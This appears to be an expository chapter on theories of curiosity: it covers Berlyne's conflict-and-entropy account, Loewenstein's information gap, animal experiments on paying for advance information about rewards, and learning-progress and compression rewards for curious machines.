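An ideal learner would also have gained at least as much from the most surprising events as from less surprising ones. After four toys in a row, another toy gives the predictor 0.02 bits of information about the odds, while an empty space gives it 0.49 bits. Infants that looked where an ideal learner would gain most should therefore have been especially interested in the empty space. To explain why they looked away, one has to assume that infants cannot learn as much as the predictor does, but the experiment did not measure what they learned.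 Kidd and colleagues found that the predictor's remaining uncertainty about the odds had no significant effect on looking away. This was not a strong test, because that uncertainty falls mostly with the number of events seen, which the analysis had already taken into account.

People can lose interest in a trivia question even when the answer is certain to be available. Kidd and Hayden describe an experiment in which people were most curious when they had some idea of the answer but were unsure. Those with no idea were less curious, though they presumably had more to learn. This result fits a preference for the next thing one can learn, if people find an answer easier to absorb when they already know something about the subject.

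The touchscreen experiment also fits this explanation, because the macaques could learn where the moderate button's puppet tended to appear, and had to learn it again whenever the spot moved. They soon had nothing left to learn from the predictable button, and the random one had no pattern to learn. But the moderate button also differed from the other two in how widely it scattered the puppet. A cleaner test would offer two buttons with the same scatter, one producing a sequence the animals could learn and the other random positions.

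## Uncertainty and the absolute strength of competing responses

People with no idea of the answer to a trivia question are more uncertain than people with some idea, yet they tend to be less curious. Berlyne's "Uncertainty and Conflict" (1957) offers an explanation. He argued that a puzzling stimulus arouses several incompatible responses, and that curiosity depends on how strong these responses are as well as how evenly they compete.

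In this theory, a response can be moving a hand, recognising a face, thinking of an answer or predicting who will win a match. *The Curious U* (Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone trying to remember which planet is the hottest. A person who knows a little astronomy may be torn between Venus and Mercury, because both come to mind strongly and at most one is right. For a person who knows almost nothing about planets, all eight might come to mind, but only weakly.

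Berlyne used the term "conflict" for the state that these competing responses produce. In *Conflict and Arousal* (1966), he held that ambiguous, surprising or complex things produce conflict and so raise arousal. According to Ten and colleagues, he later relied less on arousal and proposed that conflict leads directly to curiosity.

### Measuring conflict

Berlyne wanted a measure of conflict to rise with the number of competing responses, how nearly equal they are in strength, how incompatible they are, and their absolute strength. Wu (2015), in *Computational Curiosity*, describes three sources of incompatibility. Some responses are impossible to perform at once, like stepping forwards and backwards. Others become incompatible through learning, as when people learn not to frown while shaking hands. Still others are too much to do at the same time, like reading two books.

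Berlyne measured uncertainty with entropy, a quantity from information theory. To calculate it, one groups the possible responses into classes and gives each class a probability equal to its share of the total response strength. If the response "Venus" has a strength of 10 and "Mercury" a strength of 1, their probabilities are 10/11 and 1/11, and the entropy is 0.44 bits. If the two are equally strong, the entropy is 1 bit.

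Entropy meets the first two of Berlyne's conditions. It rises with the number of equally strong responses, and for a given number of responses it is highest when their strengths are equal. It does not measure incompatibility, because the calculation assumes that the responses exclude one another. It also ignores absolute strength. Multiplying every strength by ten leaves each response's share of the total unchanged, so two equally weak responses give 1 bit, as do two equally strong ones. Similarly, a fair coin toss carries 1 bit of uncertainty regardless of the stakes.

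Berlyne therefore scaled the entropy by the strength of the responses. In Ten and colleagues' version of his rule, conflict is the average strength of the responses multiplied by their entropy, and curiosity rises with conflict. One could also multiply the entropy by the total strength. The units of strength in this table are arbitrary.

| Strengths of the responses | Entropy | Average strength × entropy | Total strength × entropy |
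|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 bit | 1 | 2 |
| 10 and 1 | 0.44 bits | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 10 and 10 | 1 bit | 10 | 20 |
| 10, 10 and 1 | 1.23 bits | 8.6 | 25.8 |
| 1,000 and 1 | 0.011 bits | 5.7 | 11.4 |

The first two rows show why the scaling matters. Two weak but equal responses are more uncertain than a strong response with a weak rival when uncertainty is measured by entropy alone, but less uncertain when strength is included.

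The rule can also explain why curiosity peaks at an intermediate level of knowledge. If the person who knows almost nothing thinks of all eight planets with a strength of 0.5 each, the entropy is 3 bits but the average strength is only 0.5, so the conflict is 1.5. For the person torn between Venus and Mercury, each with a strength of 10, the entropy is only 1 bit but the conflict is 10. For an expert who thinks only of Venus, the entropy and the conflict are both zero, however strong the response. On this account, people prefer intermediate uncertainty only because the greatest uncertainty usually comes with the weakest responses.

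### Two difficulties with the arithmetic

Average and total strength rank cases with two responses in the same order of conflict, but the rankings can differ when the number of responses changes. If the person torn between Venus and Mercury also thinks faintly of Mars, the average falls so much that conflict drops from 10 to 8.6. This violates Berlyne's first condition, that more competing responses should mean more conflict. Even a third response with hardly any strength would lower the score to about 6.7, so the result depends on which weak responses the researcher counts. With total strength, adding a response always increases conflict, and a response of almost no strength adds almost nothing.

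The last row of the table is a problem for both versions. Someone whose belief in Venus has a strength of 1,000, against 1 for Mercury, has almost no uncertainty. Yet the rule assigns this person more conflict than someone whose belief in Venus has a strength of 10, because strength has grown faster than entropy has fallen. The expected drop in curiosity, and therefore the peak, occurs only if learning weakens the wrong answers as well as strengthening the right one. People may well learn facts about planets this way, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

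### A test with lights and a buzzer

To test whether absolute strength adds anything, an experimenter has to vary it while keeping the competing responses equal in strength. In 1951, before Berlyne's article, Judson Brown and I. E. Farber proposed that conflict depends on both the relative and the absolute strengths of competing responses, and that conflict adds to drive, making whatever response occurs more vigorous. Yelen (1969), in *The effects of strength of competing responses during conflict*, noted that the relationship had received little experimental attention and tested it on 64 male students.

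The students learned to wait for a yellow light, then press the left-hand switch if the first signal had been a white light or the right-hand switch if it had been a buzzer. During training, the yellow light came four seconds after the first signal. In the tests it came after one, two, three or four seconds, because Yelen expected a change from the usual wait to weaken the responses. On some test trials the white light and the buzzer came together, and the students could press either switch.

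Yelen also tried to make one response stronger than the other by pairing its signal with an electric shock in training. This failed, since the two responses were about equally fast when tested separately. The failure is useful here because two equally strong responses should give about 1 bit of uncertainty at every length of wait. When both signals came together, the students responded faster than to either signal alone, and their speed appeared to rise exponentially with the absolute strength of the two responses.

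So strength seemed to matter even with uncertainty roughly fixed. But it affected speed, and the students had nothing to be curious about. There is also a simpler explanation than extra drive, because a race between the two responses would produce much the same results without any conflict. Suppose each response, when prepared alone, takes either 200 or 300 milliseconds with equal probability, for an average of 250. If a student prepares both independently and makes whichever is ready first, the average falls to 225, because both are slow only a quarter of the time. Making both responses faster would also reduce the time until the first is ready.

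### Strength is hard to measure

Evidence that people seek more information when they are more uncertain is also mixed. In one experiment, 54 undergraduates at the University of Delaware made ten decisions and could ask for up to five extra pieces of information before each. The initial uncertainty of the problem did not affect how much they asked for. Among the more uncertain problems, greater uncertainty went with less searching (a correlation of −0.71).

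Conflict theory could explain this if the most uncertain problems also aroused the weakest responses. But it could explain almost any result that way if researchers inferred strong responses whenever people were curious and weak ones whenever they weren't. To avoid this circular reasoning, they need to measure the strength of the responses independently of curiosity.

One possible measure is response time. *Complexity, response competition, and preference* (1977) describes an experiment in which 60 undergraduates saw shapes resembling Chinese characters and said the first thing that came to mind. They took longer when the shapes had more lines, and the experimenters interpreted the delay as competition between responses. But a delay could mean either that several strong associations are interfering with one another or that the shape brings hardly anything to mind. For Berlyne, the first case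 involves a lot of conflict and the second very little. Shapes with more lines may also take longer to look at.

Yelen found that conflict made people faster, whereas in the experiment with the characters, slower responses are taken as a sign of conflict. The tasks differ enough to explain this, since Yelen's students could press either switch and didn't need to resolve a conflict between the two. Still, response time can't be a general measure of conflict.

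The formula also needs more than a ranking of response strengths. Entropy depends on the ratios between strengths, so the scale must have a true zero. If a researcher's scale adds 10 to every strength, responses of 10 and 1 become 20 and 11, and their entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.94 bits although the person's state of mind is the same. Speeds, ratings and confidence scores have no obvious point at which the strength of a response is zero. Researchers can instead ask people how probable each answer is, which gives the entropy but not the absolute strengths.

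### Loewenstein's information gap

In *The psychology of curiosity* (1994), the economist and psychologist George Loewenstein replaced competing responses with a feeling people can notice in themselves. He defined curiosity as the feeling of deprivation that comes from perceiving a gap in one's knowledge or understanding. The idea of a gap goes back at least to William James, who described "an inconsistency or a gap" in knowledge in 1890 (quoted in Marvin and Shohamy, 2016). Marvin and Shohamy consider Loewenstein's version new because it tries to describe more concretely why information is valuable to the person who wants it.

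Loewenstein thought that earlier theories had not explained which situations make people curious, or why people deliberately expose themselves to curiosity. They had also left out some of its most familiar features: it can be intense but passes quickly, it makes people act on impulse, and the answer often disappoints them. A gap in knowledge explains some of this rather well. Curiosity can vanish as soon as attention moves elsewhere, even though the person is no better informed. It is harder to explain why people seek out puzzles if curiosity is a feeling of deprivation, but Wu reports that Loewenstein took pleasure to be the main aim of satisfying curiosity, and people can put up with deprivation for the pleasure of ending it.

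In 2018 Russell Golman and Loewenstein gave the theory a mathematical form. Ten and colleagues interpret their work as implying that curiosity about a question rises with its entropy multiplied by a weight for the attention it gets, though Golman and Loewenstein did not write an equation for curiosity themselves. Attention increases with the question's importance and with surprise. Before the first toss of the coin that is either fair or two-headed, everyone who knows the set-up faces 0.811 bits of uncertainty about how it will land. Someone who has bet on tails gives the question more weight than a passer-by does, so the bettor should be more curious.

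This looks like Berlyne's rule with a new multiplier, importance, in place of the average strength of the competing responses. Ten and colleagues call that average strength the "importance" of the uncertainty, but the two can differ. A half-remembered line from an advertisement can bring two versions strongly to mind even though it doesn't matter which is right. A patient waiting for the result of a test for a disease they have never heard of may have only vague ideas about what it could show, yet care about little else. Average strength would be high for the advertisement and low for the test, while importance would be low for the advertisement and high for the test. If the patient is the more curious of the two, that favours importance as the multiplier. The information-gap theory can also explain strong curiosity about the advertisement, because attention need not follow importance, but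 that flexibility again makes the theory harder to test.

### On the tip of the tongue

Some curiosity seems to involve no rival answers. When an actor's name is on the tip of someone's tongue, they may remember the actor's face, the films and the first letter of the name, and badly want the name itself. These memories don't compete. Ten and colleagues conclude that conflict may be enough to cause curiosity but isn't necessary for it.

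Janet Metcalfe and colleagues explain such cases by familiarity. In their theory, curiosity rises ever more steeply with the feeling that one knows the answer, then drops to zero when one retrieves it. Like Berlyne's theory, this predicts low curiosity about wholly unfamiliar questions, but it doesn't require a second candidate answer. Ten and colleagues suggest that the two theories could be combined, for instance by treating the average strength of the responses as a measure of familiarity. But multiplying that average by entropy would still give zero when there is only one response, so the combined theory would need another term to explain curiosity about a name one can't quite recall.

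Jordan Litman and colleagues measured how far people's curiosity generally takes the form of interest, a pleasant wish to find out something new, and how far it takes the form of deprivation, an uncomfortable need to know. People who scored high on interest were more curious about trivia questions whose answers they did not know, while people who scored high on deprivation were more curious about questions whose answers were on the tip of the tongue. Ten and colleagues connect deprivation with theories based on uncertainty, including Berlyne's. This connection does not fit well with their own observation that having a name on the tip of one's tongue is not a state of conflict, because deprivation predicted curiosity in that state.

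### Good news, bad news and stakes

In a lottery, the experimenter sets the probabilities and the prizes, and so can vary uncertainty without having to estimate the strength of anyone's responses. In *Curiosity or savouring?*, van Lieshout, Traast and colleagues (2021) varied a lottery's uncertainty, its average value and whether people stood to gain or lose. People were more curious about more uncertain outcomes, and more curious about gains than losses. Uncertainty had about the same effect on curiosity for gains and losses, and the researchers concluded that wanting to reduce uncertainty and wanting good news are separate motives.

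If uncertainty were multiplied by a larger number for prospective gains than for losses, the difference in curiosity between them should have grown with uncertainty. With multipliers of 2 and 1, for example, the difference would be 0.5 at half a bit and 1 at one bit. It did not grow, which is weak evidence against a product. People's ratings may rise more slowly than their curiosity does, and if ratings follow the logarithm of curiosity, a product turns into a sum and the pattern disappears. Gain and loss are also not the same as importance. Someone may care more about losing ten euros than about winning ten, yet prefer not to hear about the loss. Golman and Loewenstein allow for this by including how pleasant or unpleasant a belief is, separately from its weight. Berlyne's rule does not include this.

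In *Uncertainty increases curiosity, but decreases happiness*, van Lieshout, de Lange and Cools (2021) had people rate their curiosity and happiness during a lottery. As uncertainty rose, people became more curious but less happy. This is what we would expect if people want to escape uncertainty, as Berlyne and Loewenstein thought, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that uncertainty is itself rewarding. It doesn't show that the unhappiness causes the curiosity, since a lottery could easily produce both. People may also still enjoy uncertainty in a detective story, where they have no money to lose.

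### Importance as future use

*A rational analysis of curiosity* (2017) gives importance a more definite meaning. It proposes that people are curious about whatever would most increase the usefulness of their knowledge for responding to things they will meet later. In the form that Ten and colleagues describe, the value of someone's knowledge is the sum, over everything they might meet, of the probability of meeting it multiplied by their confidence that they would respond correctly. Raising one's confidence from 0.5 to 0.7 for a word with a 1 in 10 chance of coming up adds 0.02 to this sum, while raising it from 0 to 0.9 for a word with a 1 in 1,000 chance adds only 0.0009.

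People can prefer to study things they partly know even when there are no competing responses. Let c be a person's confidence about something, from 0 to 1. Suppose an hour of study raises c in proportion to what is missing, 1 − c. If everything is equally likely to come up, the best thing to study is whatever the person knows least about. But the things people already know something about are often the things they keep encountering. If the probability of encountering something is proportional to c, the benefit of an hour's study is proportional to c(1 − c), which is highest at a confidence of 0.5 and falls to about a third of that at 0.1 or 0.9.

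The two accounts predict different results when an experimenter separates familiarity from future use. Suppose people learn that one of two equally puzzling subjects will come up again tomorrow and the other never will. Berlyne's rule predicts equal curiosity about both if their competing answers are equally strong, while the rational analysis predicts more curiosity about the first. The second result would make it harder to call the curiosity purely intrinsic, because it would depend partly on how useful the answer is. But people would not have to work out that use each time. They could generally like subjects that keep coming up, and stay curious about them even when the answer has no use.

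## Paying to learn about a reward that cannot be changed

To separate curiosity from good planning, psychologists have offered animals information that they cannot use to get more reward. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* (Ajuwon, Ojeda and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment that started this line of work, which Wyckoff ran with pigeons in the early 1950s. Pecking a white key brought food every 30 seconds in rich periods and nothing in poor ones. The periods alternated unpredictably, and the key stayed white in both unless the pigeon stepped on a pedal. The pedal turned the key red in a rich period and green in a poor one, but had no effect on the food.

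The pigeons readily learned to step on the pedal. Psychologists call this an observing response, an action that produces a signal about what is coming without changing it. If rich and poor periods are equally likely, either colour removes 1 bit of uncertainty. The signal had some practical use, since a pigeon that saw green could stop pecking and save its effort. In many later experiments, food arrives after a fixed wait whatever the animal does, so there is less effort to save.

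### Good news and bad news

The information hypothesis, which goes back to Berlyne, is that animals observe because reducing uncertainty is itself reinforcing. The rival explanation is that the red key is a secondary reinforcer, which the pigeon values only because food has often followed it.

The second explanation also implies that the green key should repel the pigeon, so it needs the extra assumption that red attracts the pigeon more than green repels it. Suppose a signal's value equals the probability of food when it appears, so that red is worth 1, green 0 and white 0.5. Stepping on the pedal then produces a signal worth 0.5 on average, the same as leaving the key white, and the pigeon has no reason to step on it. There is some independent reason to expect red to have the stronger effect, because standard theories of conditioning assume that animals learn more from food than from its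 absence.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about bad news, meaning a signal that appears only when no food is coming. If reducing uncertainty is reinforcing, bad news should keep an animal observing as effectively as a signal that appears only when food is coming. If the signal gets its value from food, only good news should work. Several teams found that bad news alone did not keep pigeons observing, and the information hypothesis fell out of favour.

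Ajuwon, Ojeda and colleagues tried the test on 24 rats. Pressing either of two levers gave a 50 per cent chance of sugar pellets ten seconds later. The uninformative lever produced one of two sounds unrelated to the outcome. For eight rats, the informative lever produced one sound when food was coming and another when it was not. For another eight, it produced a sound only when food was coming, and for the last eight, only when no food was coming. In the last three of 14 daily sessions, the rats with a sound for each outcome chose the informative lever 99.8 per cent of the time, those with only the food sound 98.8 per cent, and those with only the no-food sound 90 per cent.

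This result may not support the information hypothesis as strongly as it seems to, because for the rats with only the bad-news sound, silence on the informative lever meant that food was coming. The rats seem to have known this, since they kept their heads in the food tray for an average of 1.76 seconds during the silence and 0.70 seconds during the sound. Silence could therefore have become a secondary reinforcer, though a less noticeable one than a sound.

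The rats with only the bad-news sound also took longer to develop their preference. This counts against the pure information hypothesis, because both sounds settle the same uncertainty and should be equally reinforcing. But when only one lever was available and the experimenters timed how quickly the rats pressed it, leaving out either sound weakened the preference for the informative lever by the same amount. Ajuwon and colleagues conclude that the information hypothesis cannot explain all their results, though both mechanisms could be at work.

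The information hypothesis also predicts that a signal should be most attractive when food and no food are equally likely, because the signal then removes the most uncertainty. *To know or not to know?*, a review of this research by Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024), cites one team that found this effect in pigeons and another that did not.

### Pigeons that give up food

When both options bring equal amounts of food, a pigeon loses no food by choosing the informative one, so even a slight preference could decide the choice. In 2010 Stagner and Zentall made the informative option yield less food than the other. *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons* describes the usual design. If the pigeon pecks the left key, it sees a red light 20 per cent of the time, and food always follows ten seconds later. The other 80 per cent of the time it sees a blue light, and no food comes. If it pecks the right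 key, it sees a green or a yellow light, and food follows either of them half the time. The right key yields food two and a half times as often as the left, but hungry pigeons still tend to choose the left.

Animals sometimes give up food to learn about a reward they cannot change. In *Gambling-like behavior in pigeons*, birds earned an average of 51.2 food rewards over five sessions when lights signalled the outcome of the poorer option, compared with 91.5 when the lights did not. Pigeons and starlings have chosen an informative option that gave only a fifth as much food as the alternative. Rats seem less willing to give up food for information. They have given up at least 20 per cent of their food for it, but in several studies they did not prefer the informative option when it gave less food.

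Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, proposed that this behaviour would be beneficial outside the laboratory. A starling or other predator can abandon a chase and look for something else if it learns that its prey will escape. Suppose a chase takes ten seconds. A bird that succeeds half the time but learns the outcome only at the end catches one prey for every 20 seconds of chasing. A bird that succeeds a fifth of the time but knows the outcome at once spends no time chasing prey that will escape, so it catches one for every ten seconds of chasing. In this example, the advantage disappears if finding the next prey takes more than about three seconds. In the laboratory the bird has to wait the full ten seconds either way, but it may choose as if it could leave.

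The starlings' choices fit this idea. They strongly preferred the poorer option when the signal came just after their choice, but not when it came just before the outcome, when little time was left to save. If this idea is right, the animals are trying to get food efficiently and need not value information at all. The original version could not explain why rats give up the informative option when it yields much less food, but later pigeon studies extended it to cover differences between species.

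Goldfish learned what the signals meant but did not prefer the informative option, according to the 2024 review by Ajuwon and colleagues. The researchers who tested the goldfish argued that conditioning is widespread among animals, so if it were enough to produce the preference, goldfish should have shown it too. The species that do prefer information may therefore have some further mechanism for reducing uncertainty, although a result from one species of fish is limited evidence for this.

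Even pigeons can value information less than getting food soon. *Hungry pigeons prefer sooner rare food over later likely food* (2024) compared birds' preferences for a shorter wait, a higher chance of food and earlier information. Hungry birds preferred the shorter wait and were indifferent between the other two. After they had eaten, they no longer preferred any of the three.

### Monkeys, mice and dopamine

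Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, gave two rhesus macaques a choice between two coloured targets on a screen. The monkeys chose by looking at a target, and a few seconds later they got a large or a small drink of water, each with a probability of 1/2 regardless of the choice. Before the drink came, one target produced a shape that showed how large the drink would be, and the other produced a shape unrelated to the drink's size. Within days, one monkey was choosing the informative target about 80 per cent of the time and the other monkey was choosing it nearly always.

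Advance warning might have helped the monkeys enjoy the water more, for instance by letting them tense their cheek muscles in time. The experimenters therefore ran a second task in which both targets led to an informative shape well before the water arrived, but one did so sooner. The monkeys preferred that target about as strongly as before. When the experimenters swapped the colours, the monkeys switched their choices.

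Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka also recorded from 47 midbrain neurons that they took to be dopamine neurons. These fired more when a shape signaled a large drink and less when it signaled a small one, consistent with a reward prediction error. They also tended to fire more when the informative target appeared on its own and less when the other target did, before the monkey knew how large the drink would be. This difference was larger in the monkey with the stronger preference for the informative target. In the other monkey, it was larger on days when that preference was stronger.

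Unlike the dopamine responses to novelty, these responses depended on what the target led to rather than on how unfamiliar it was. They show that the monkeys' brains assigned more value to the informative target, but not why. If a signal for a large drink attracts a monkey more than a signal for a small one repels it, the informative target should gain value from that alone. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka acknowledge that their study leaves this open. *Pavlovian-Instrumental Interaction in ‘Observing Behavior’* (Beierholm and Dayan, 2010) presents a model that gives information no value. The preference in this model is a side effect of automatic reactions to signals for reward, which bias what the animal learns to choose.

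Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin (2015), in *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes*, found that macaques also reliably gave up water to see the information. According to the University of Rochester, where Blanchard and Hayden worked, the monkeys accepted up to 25 per cent less water. They wanted the information more when more water was at stake. This fits the idea that curiosity depends on uncertainty multiplied by importance, but it could also be because good news is more pleasant when the reward is larger.

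Jennifer Bussell and colleagues at Columbia University reported similar results in mice in July 2026. *Wouldn't you like to know?* (Thau, 2026) describes how thirsty mice chose between two ports with the same chance of a sip of water. At one, a smell signalled whether water was coming, while at the other the smell gave no information. The mice chose the informative port 78 per cent of the time, and still preferred it when it gave as much as 4 to 6 microlitres less water. The information probably saved them some pointless licking, though, because they waited for the smell before licking the spout at the informative port but started licking at once at the other.

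Both teams looked at the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes that helps animals make decisions. About 20 per cent of the neurons there behaved differently when a mouse expected information, according to the Zuckerman Institute's *Brain Cells Signaling the Value of Knowledge Discovered in Mice*. The pattern for information only partly overlapped with the pattern for water, and the work on monkeys had led to a similar conclusion. Dopamine neurons seem to put water and information on a single scale, but the partial separation in the orbitofrontal cortex makes it less likely that the animals simply mistake the informative option for one with more water.

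A network that links the cortex with the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, becomes active in monkeys as they wait for information. *A neural network for information seeking* identified this network in monkeys that were learning only whether a reward was coming. It is unknown whether the same network makes them seek other kinds of information, such as what they must do to get the reward.

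### Looking forward to it

People also enjoy looking forward to a holiday once they know they are going. In *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* (2016), Kiyohito Iigaya and colleagues developed this idea into a model of observing.

Savouring alone does not explain why a monkey would prefer to know in advance whether a reward is coming. Suppose the reward comes half the time, and the monkey enjoys each second of waiting in proportion to the probability of getting it. A monkey that knows the outcome gets 1 unit of enjoyment per second when the reward is coming and none when it is not, so it averages 0.5, the same as a monkey that does not know. The model therefore adds that good news, being better than expected, boosts the savouring that follows. If the boost doubles the savouring, the monkey that knows averages 1 unit per second, while the one that does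 not know still gets 0.5.

In this example, knowing is worth 1 extra unit over a two-second wait and 5 over a ten-second wait. So the account predicts that animals will want information more when the wait is longer, at least until the reward is too distant to be worth much. The mice fit this prediction, because they chose information more often when they had to wait longer for their water. The account also predicts that a signal just before the outcome will be nearly worthless, which fits the starlings' choices.

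But an animal that dislikes uncertainty should do the same, because a longer wait without information means more time spent uncertain, so the effect of delay doesn't distinguish the two accounts. As with secondary reinforcement, bad news is a better test, because there is nothing to savour in a loss.

Rats will also work for signals about electric shocks, but these signals show when the rat is safe as well as when a shock is coming, so the rats may be seeking good news rather than bad. People's curiosity ratings are easier to interpret. Savouring can explain why people in van Lieshout and colleagues' lotteries were less curious about losses than about gains, but not why uncertainty made them more curious about both.

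Monkeys, too, seem to have both motives. In *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement* (2016), Daddaoua, Lopes and Gottlieb let monkeys search with their eyes for signals about reward, although finding them brought no extra reward. The team concluded that the monkeys wanted both to reduce their uncertainty and to see signals for good outcomes, and that individuals differed in how they searched. *A prefrontal network integrates preferences for advance information about uncertain rewards* (2021) found neurons in the prefrontal cortex that combine attitudes to information about rewards with attitudes to information about punishments. An animal that wanted only good news would not obviously need such neurons.

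Threat can also make people check more. In *Free operant observing in humans*, volunteers could check which of two buttons was active. They checked more when they might be punished, but making rewards less certain had no reliable effect. They went on checking just as much after being told that the experimenters had removed the punishment, even though checking had a cost. However, the information was useful in this task, so the checking may have begun as a sensible precaution.

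### Is uncertain food more attractive?

Rats and pigeons often approach or peck a signal more vigorously when food follows it only some of the time than when food always follows it. This is surprising if animals dislike uncertainty, since they should then prefer food that always comes. Patrick Anselme explains the behavior in terms of foraging. Wild animals often search without success, and one that lost interest after each failure might starve, so uncertainty about food should strengthen the motivation to look for it.

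The effect does not appear in every kind of behaviour. During training in Ajuwon, Ojeda and colleagues' experiment, rats spent 2.98 seconds with their heads in the food tray when a sound meant that food was certain, and 2.40 seconds when it meant a 50 per cent chance of food. One difference is that a rat can sniff and gnaw a lever that signals food, but when the signal is a sound, it can approach only the tray. Uncertainty may make a signal more interesting without making the animal expect more food.

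Many animals will also press a lever or search for food while the same food lies free in a dish, which psychologists call contrafreeloading. An animal that works only for food should eat from the dish. One explanation is that working keeps the animal informed about a second source, in case the dish runs out. Hungrier animals generally do less of it, as one would expect if getting food now mattered more to them than information for later. But pressing the lever also provides movement, noise and change, which rats will work for without any food. And a lever that delivers food every time involves little uncertainty, so contrafreeloading is poor evidence that animals like uncertainty.

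In some experiments, macaques have chosen a variable-sized drink over a fixed-sized one, which seems to contradict their preference for advance information. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka point out that a monkey could choose the variable drink because large drinks impress it more, not because it enjoys being unsure. Offering a choice of advance information tests the monkey's attitude to uncertainty more cleanly, because the choice affects how long it is uncertain but not how much it drinks.

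Combining the two choices helps separate liking uncertainty from wanting to end it. Suppose an animal can choose a guaranteed amount of food, a gamble whose outcome it learns at once, or a gamble whose outcome it learns only at the end. All three give the same amount of food on average.

| What the animal wants | Certain food, or a gamble settled at once? | A gamble settled at once, or at the end? |
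|---|---|---|
| To avoid uncertainty | Certain food, or no preference | At once |
| To stay uncertain | No strong preference | At the end |
| To gain information | The gamble | At once |
| To get good news | The gamble | At once |

The pigeons, rats, mice and monkeys that preferred early signals were not trying to stay uncertain, but avoiding uncertainty does not explain all of their behaviour either. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* reports that some pigeons preferred an option that signalled food half the time to one that signalled it every time, although the second gave twice as much food. Smith and Beran found that rhesus and capuchin monkeys generally favoured a chance of a large reward over a guaranteed modest one when a signal showed the outcome in advance. The monkeys could also end the wait early, and generally did unless the signal had shown a loss.

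Good news better explains the pigeons' behavior, because bad news alone did not keep them observing. Rats and monkeys may also want information for its own sake, but the signals in these experiments were nearly always about food, water or shocks. A stronger test would offer them information about something that does not affect them. According to the 2024 review, macaques also seek counterfactual information, such as what they would have received if they had chosen differently. This information cannot be good news about a coming reward, but it might help a monkey choose better next time.

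## Information gain and learning progress as rewards

The pigeons and rats that chose early signals already knew what each light or sound meant, so on each trial they learned only whether food was coming that time. Information gain and learning progress reward an agent for more lasting knowledge, namely what it learns from an observation about how the world works, regardless of how unexpected the observation was.

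Information gain is the divergence of the agent's new beliefs from its old ones, calculated over a list of hypotheses. Learning progress compares predictions instead, so it does not need such a list. After observing x and updating its predictor, the agent receives

log₂ P_after(x) − log₂ P_before(x),

where P_before and P_after are the probabilities that the predictor gives to x before and after the update.

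For the coin that is either fair or two-headed, the predictor assigns heads a probability of 3/4 before the first toss and 5/6 after one head. That head therefore yields log₂(5/6 ÷ 3/4) = 0.152 bits of learning progress. A tail on the first toss raises the probability of tails from 1/4 to 1/2, which yields 1 bit.

| Event | Surprise | Information gain | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| First toss lands heads | 0.415 bits | 0.082 bits | 0.152 bits |
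| Second head in a row | 0.263 bits | 0.063 bits | 0.111 bits |
| Third head in a row | 0.152 bits | 0.041 bits | 0.070 bits |
| Tenth head in a row | 0.0014 bits | 0.0004 bits | 0.0007 bits |
| First toss lands tails | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Any toss after a tail | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Both rewards gradually approach zero during a run of heads, and a tail ends them immediately. Total learning progress over a run of heads never exceeds 0.415 bits, however long the run, because the probability after one toss is also the probability before the next, so the intermediate probabilities cancel in the sum.

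On average, the first toss brings 0.364 bits of learning progress and 0.311 bits of information gain. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that expected learning progress is always at least as large as expected information gain when results depend on the action but not on the current state, as with coin tosses. As the agent learns the truth, the difference between the two shrinks to zero, but so does the information left to gain.

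Learning progress can be misleading with a real neural network because the formula tests the predictor on the observation it has just trained on. A network that memorised each frame of television snow would predict that frame better afterwards and earn a reward, without getting any better at predicting the next one. Several practical methods avoid this by testing the predictor on something else.

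### Estimating what a network has learned

VIME, a method that Rein Houthooft and colleagues published in 2016, estimates information gain from changes in the weights of a neural network, which can have millions of them. The network is Bayesian, so it represents each weight by a bell curve instead of a single number. A narrower curve means less uncertainty about the weight. After the network trains on an observation, the agent's reward is the divergence of the new curves from the old ones.

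If a curve moves without changing its width, the divergence in nats is the square of the shift divided by twice the square of the standard deviation. One nat is 1.44 bits. Moving a weight from 0.30 to 0.32 gives a divergence of 0.03 bits if the standard deviation is 0.1 and 2.9 bits if it is 0.01, although a network would rarely move a weight that far when its standard deviation was that small. Hou and colleagues consider methods of this kind theoretically appealing but too computationally demanding to use easily with images.

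A method that takes less computation trains several predictors and rewards the agent where their predictions differ. Suppose half of the predictors assign heads a probability of 1, as if our coin were two-headed, and the other half assign it 0.5, as if the coin were fair. The variance of their predictions is 0.0625. After a tail rules out a two-headed coin, they all assign 0.5 and the reward is zero, even though none of them can predict the next toss. The method fails if all the predictors make the same mistake, because the agent then gets no reward for correcting it.

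In 2007 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner rewarded a robot for reducing its average error. Their program divided the robot's possible situations into regions and compared its recent errors in each region with its earlier ones. If the average error in a region has fallen from 0.8 to 0.5, the progress there is 0.3. The robot gets no reward in a region of pure noise where the error stays at 0.9, or in a region it has already mastered.

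Learning progress has to be measured by comparing prediction errors within the same region. If a robot turned from a noisy television to a blank wall, its error would drop sharply, and a program that compared each error with the previous one would wrongly count the drop as learning.

### Compression, beauty and fun

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had proposed rewarding prediction errors in 1991, later based a theory of beauty and fun on learning progress. He started from the fact that a good predictor is also a good compressor, because an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for an event of probability p. Compression progress is the number of bits an observer saves when it finds a shorter way to describe everything it has seen so far.

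An observer who believes a coin is fair needs 100 bits to record 100 heads. If the observer then realises that the coin has two heads, they can record the same tosses as "all heads" and save almost 100 bits. No such discovery is possible with 100 tosses of a coin that really is fair. Unlike the formula for learning progress, compression progress applies the new predictor to the whole history, so the reward for an insight includes the bits saved on all the past data it explains.

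Schmidhuber claimed that, among things an observer regards as comparable, the most beautiful is the one that takes the fewest bits to describe given what the observer already knows. Something is interesting, he argued, while the observer is still learning to describe it in fewer bits. A familiar face can therefore remain beautiful after it has stopped being interesting. A joke is funny because the punchline suddenly makes the story easier to compress. He also applied this idea to music, art and science.

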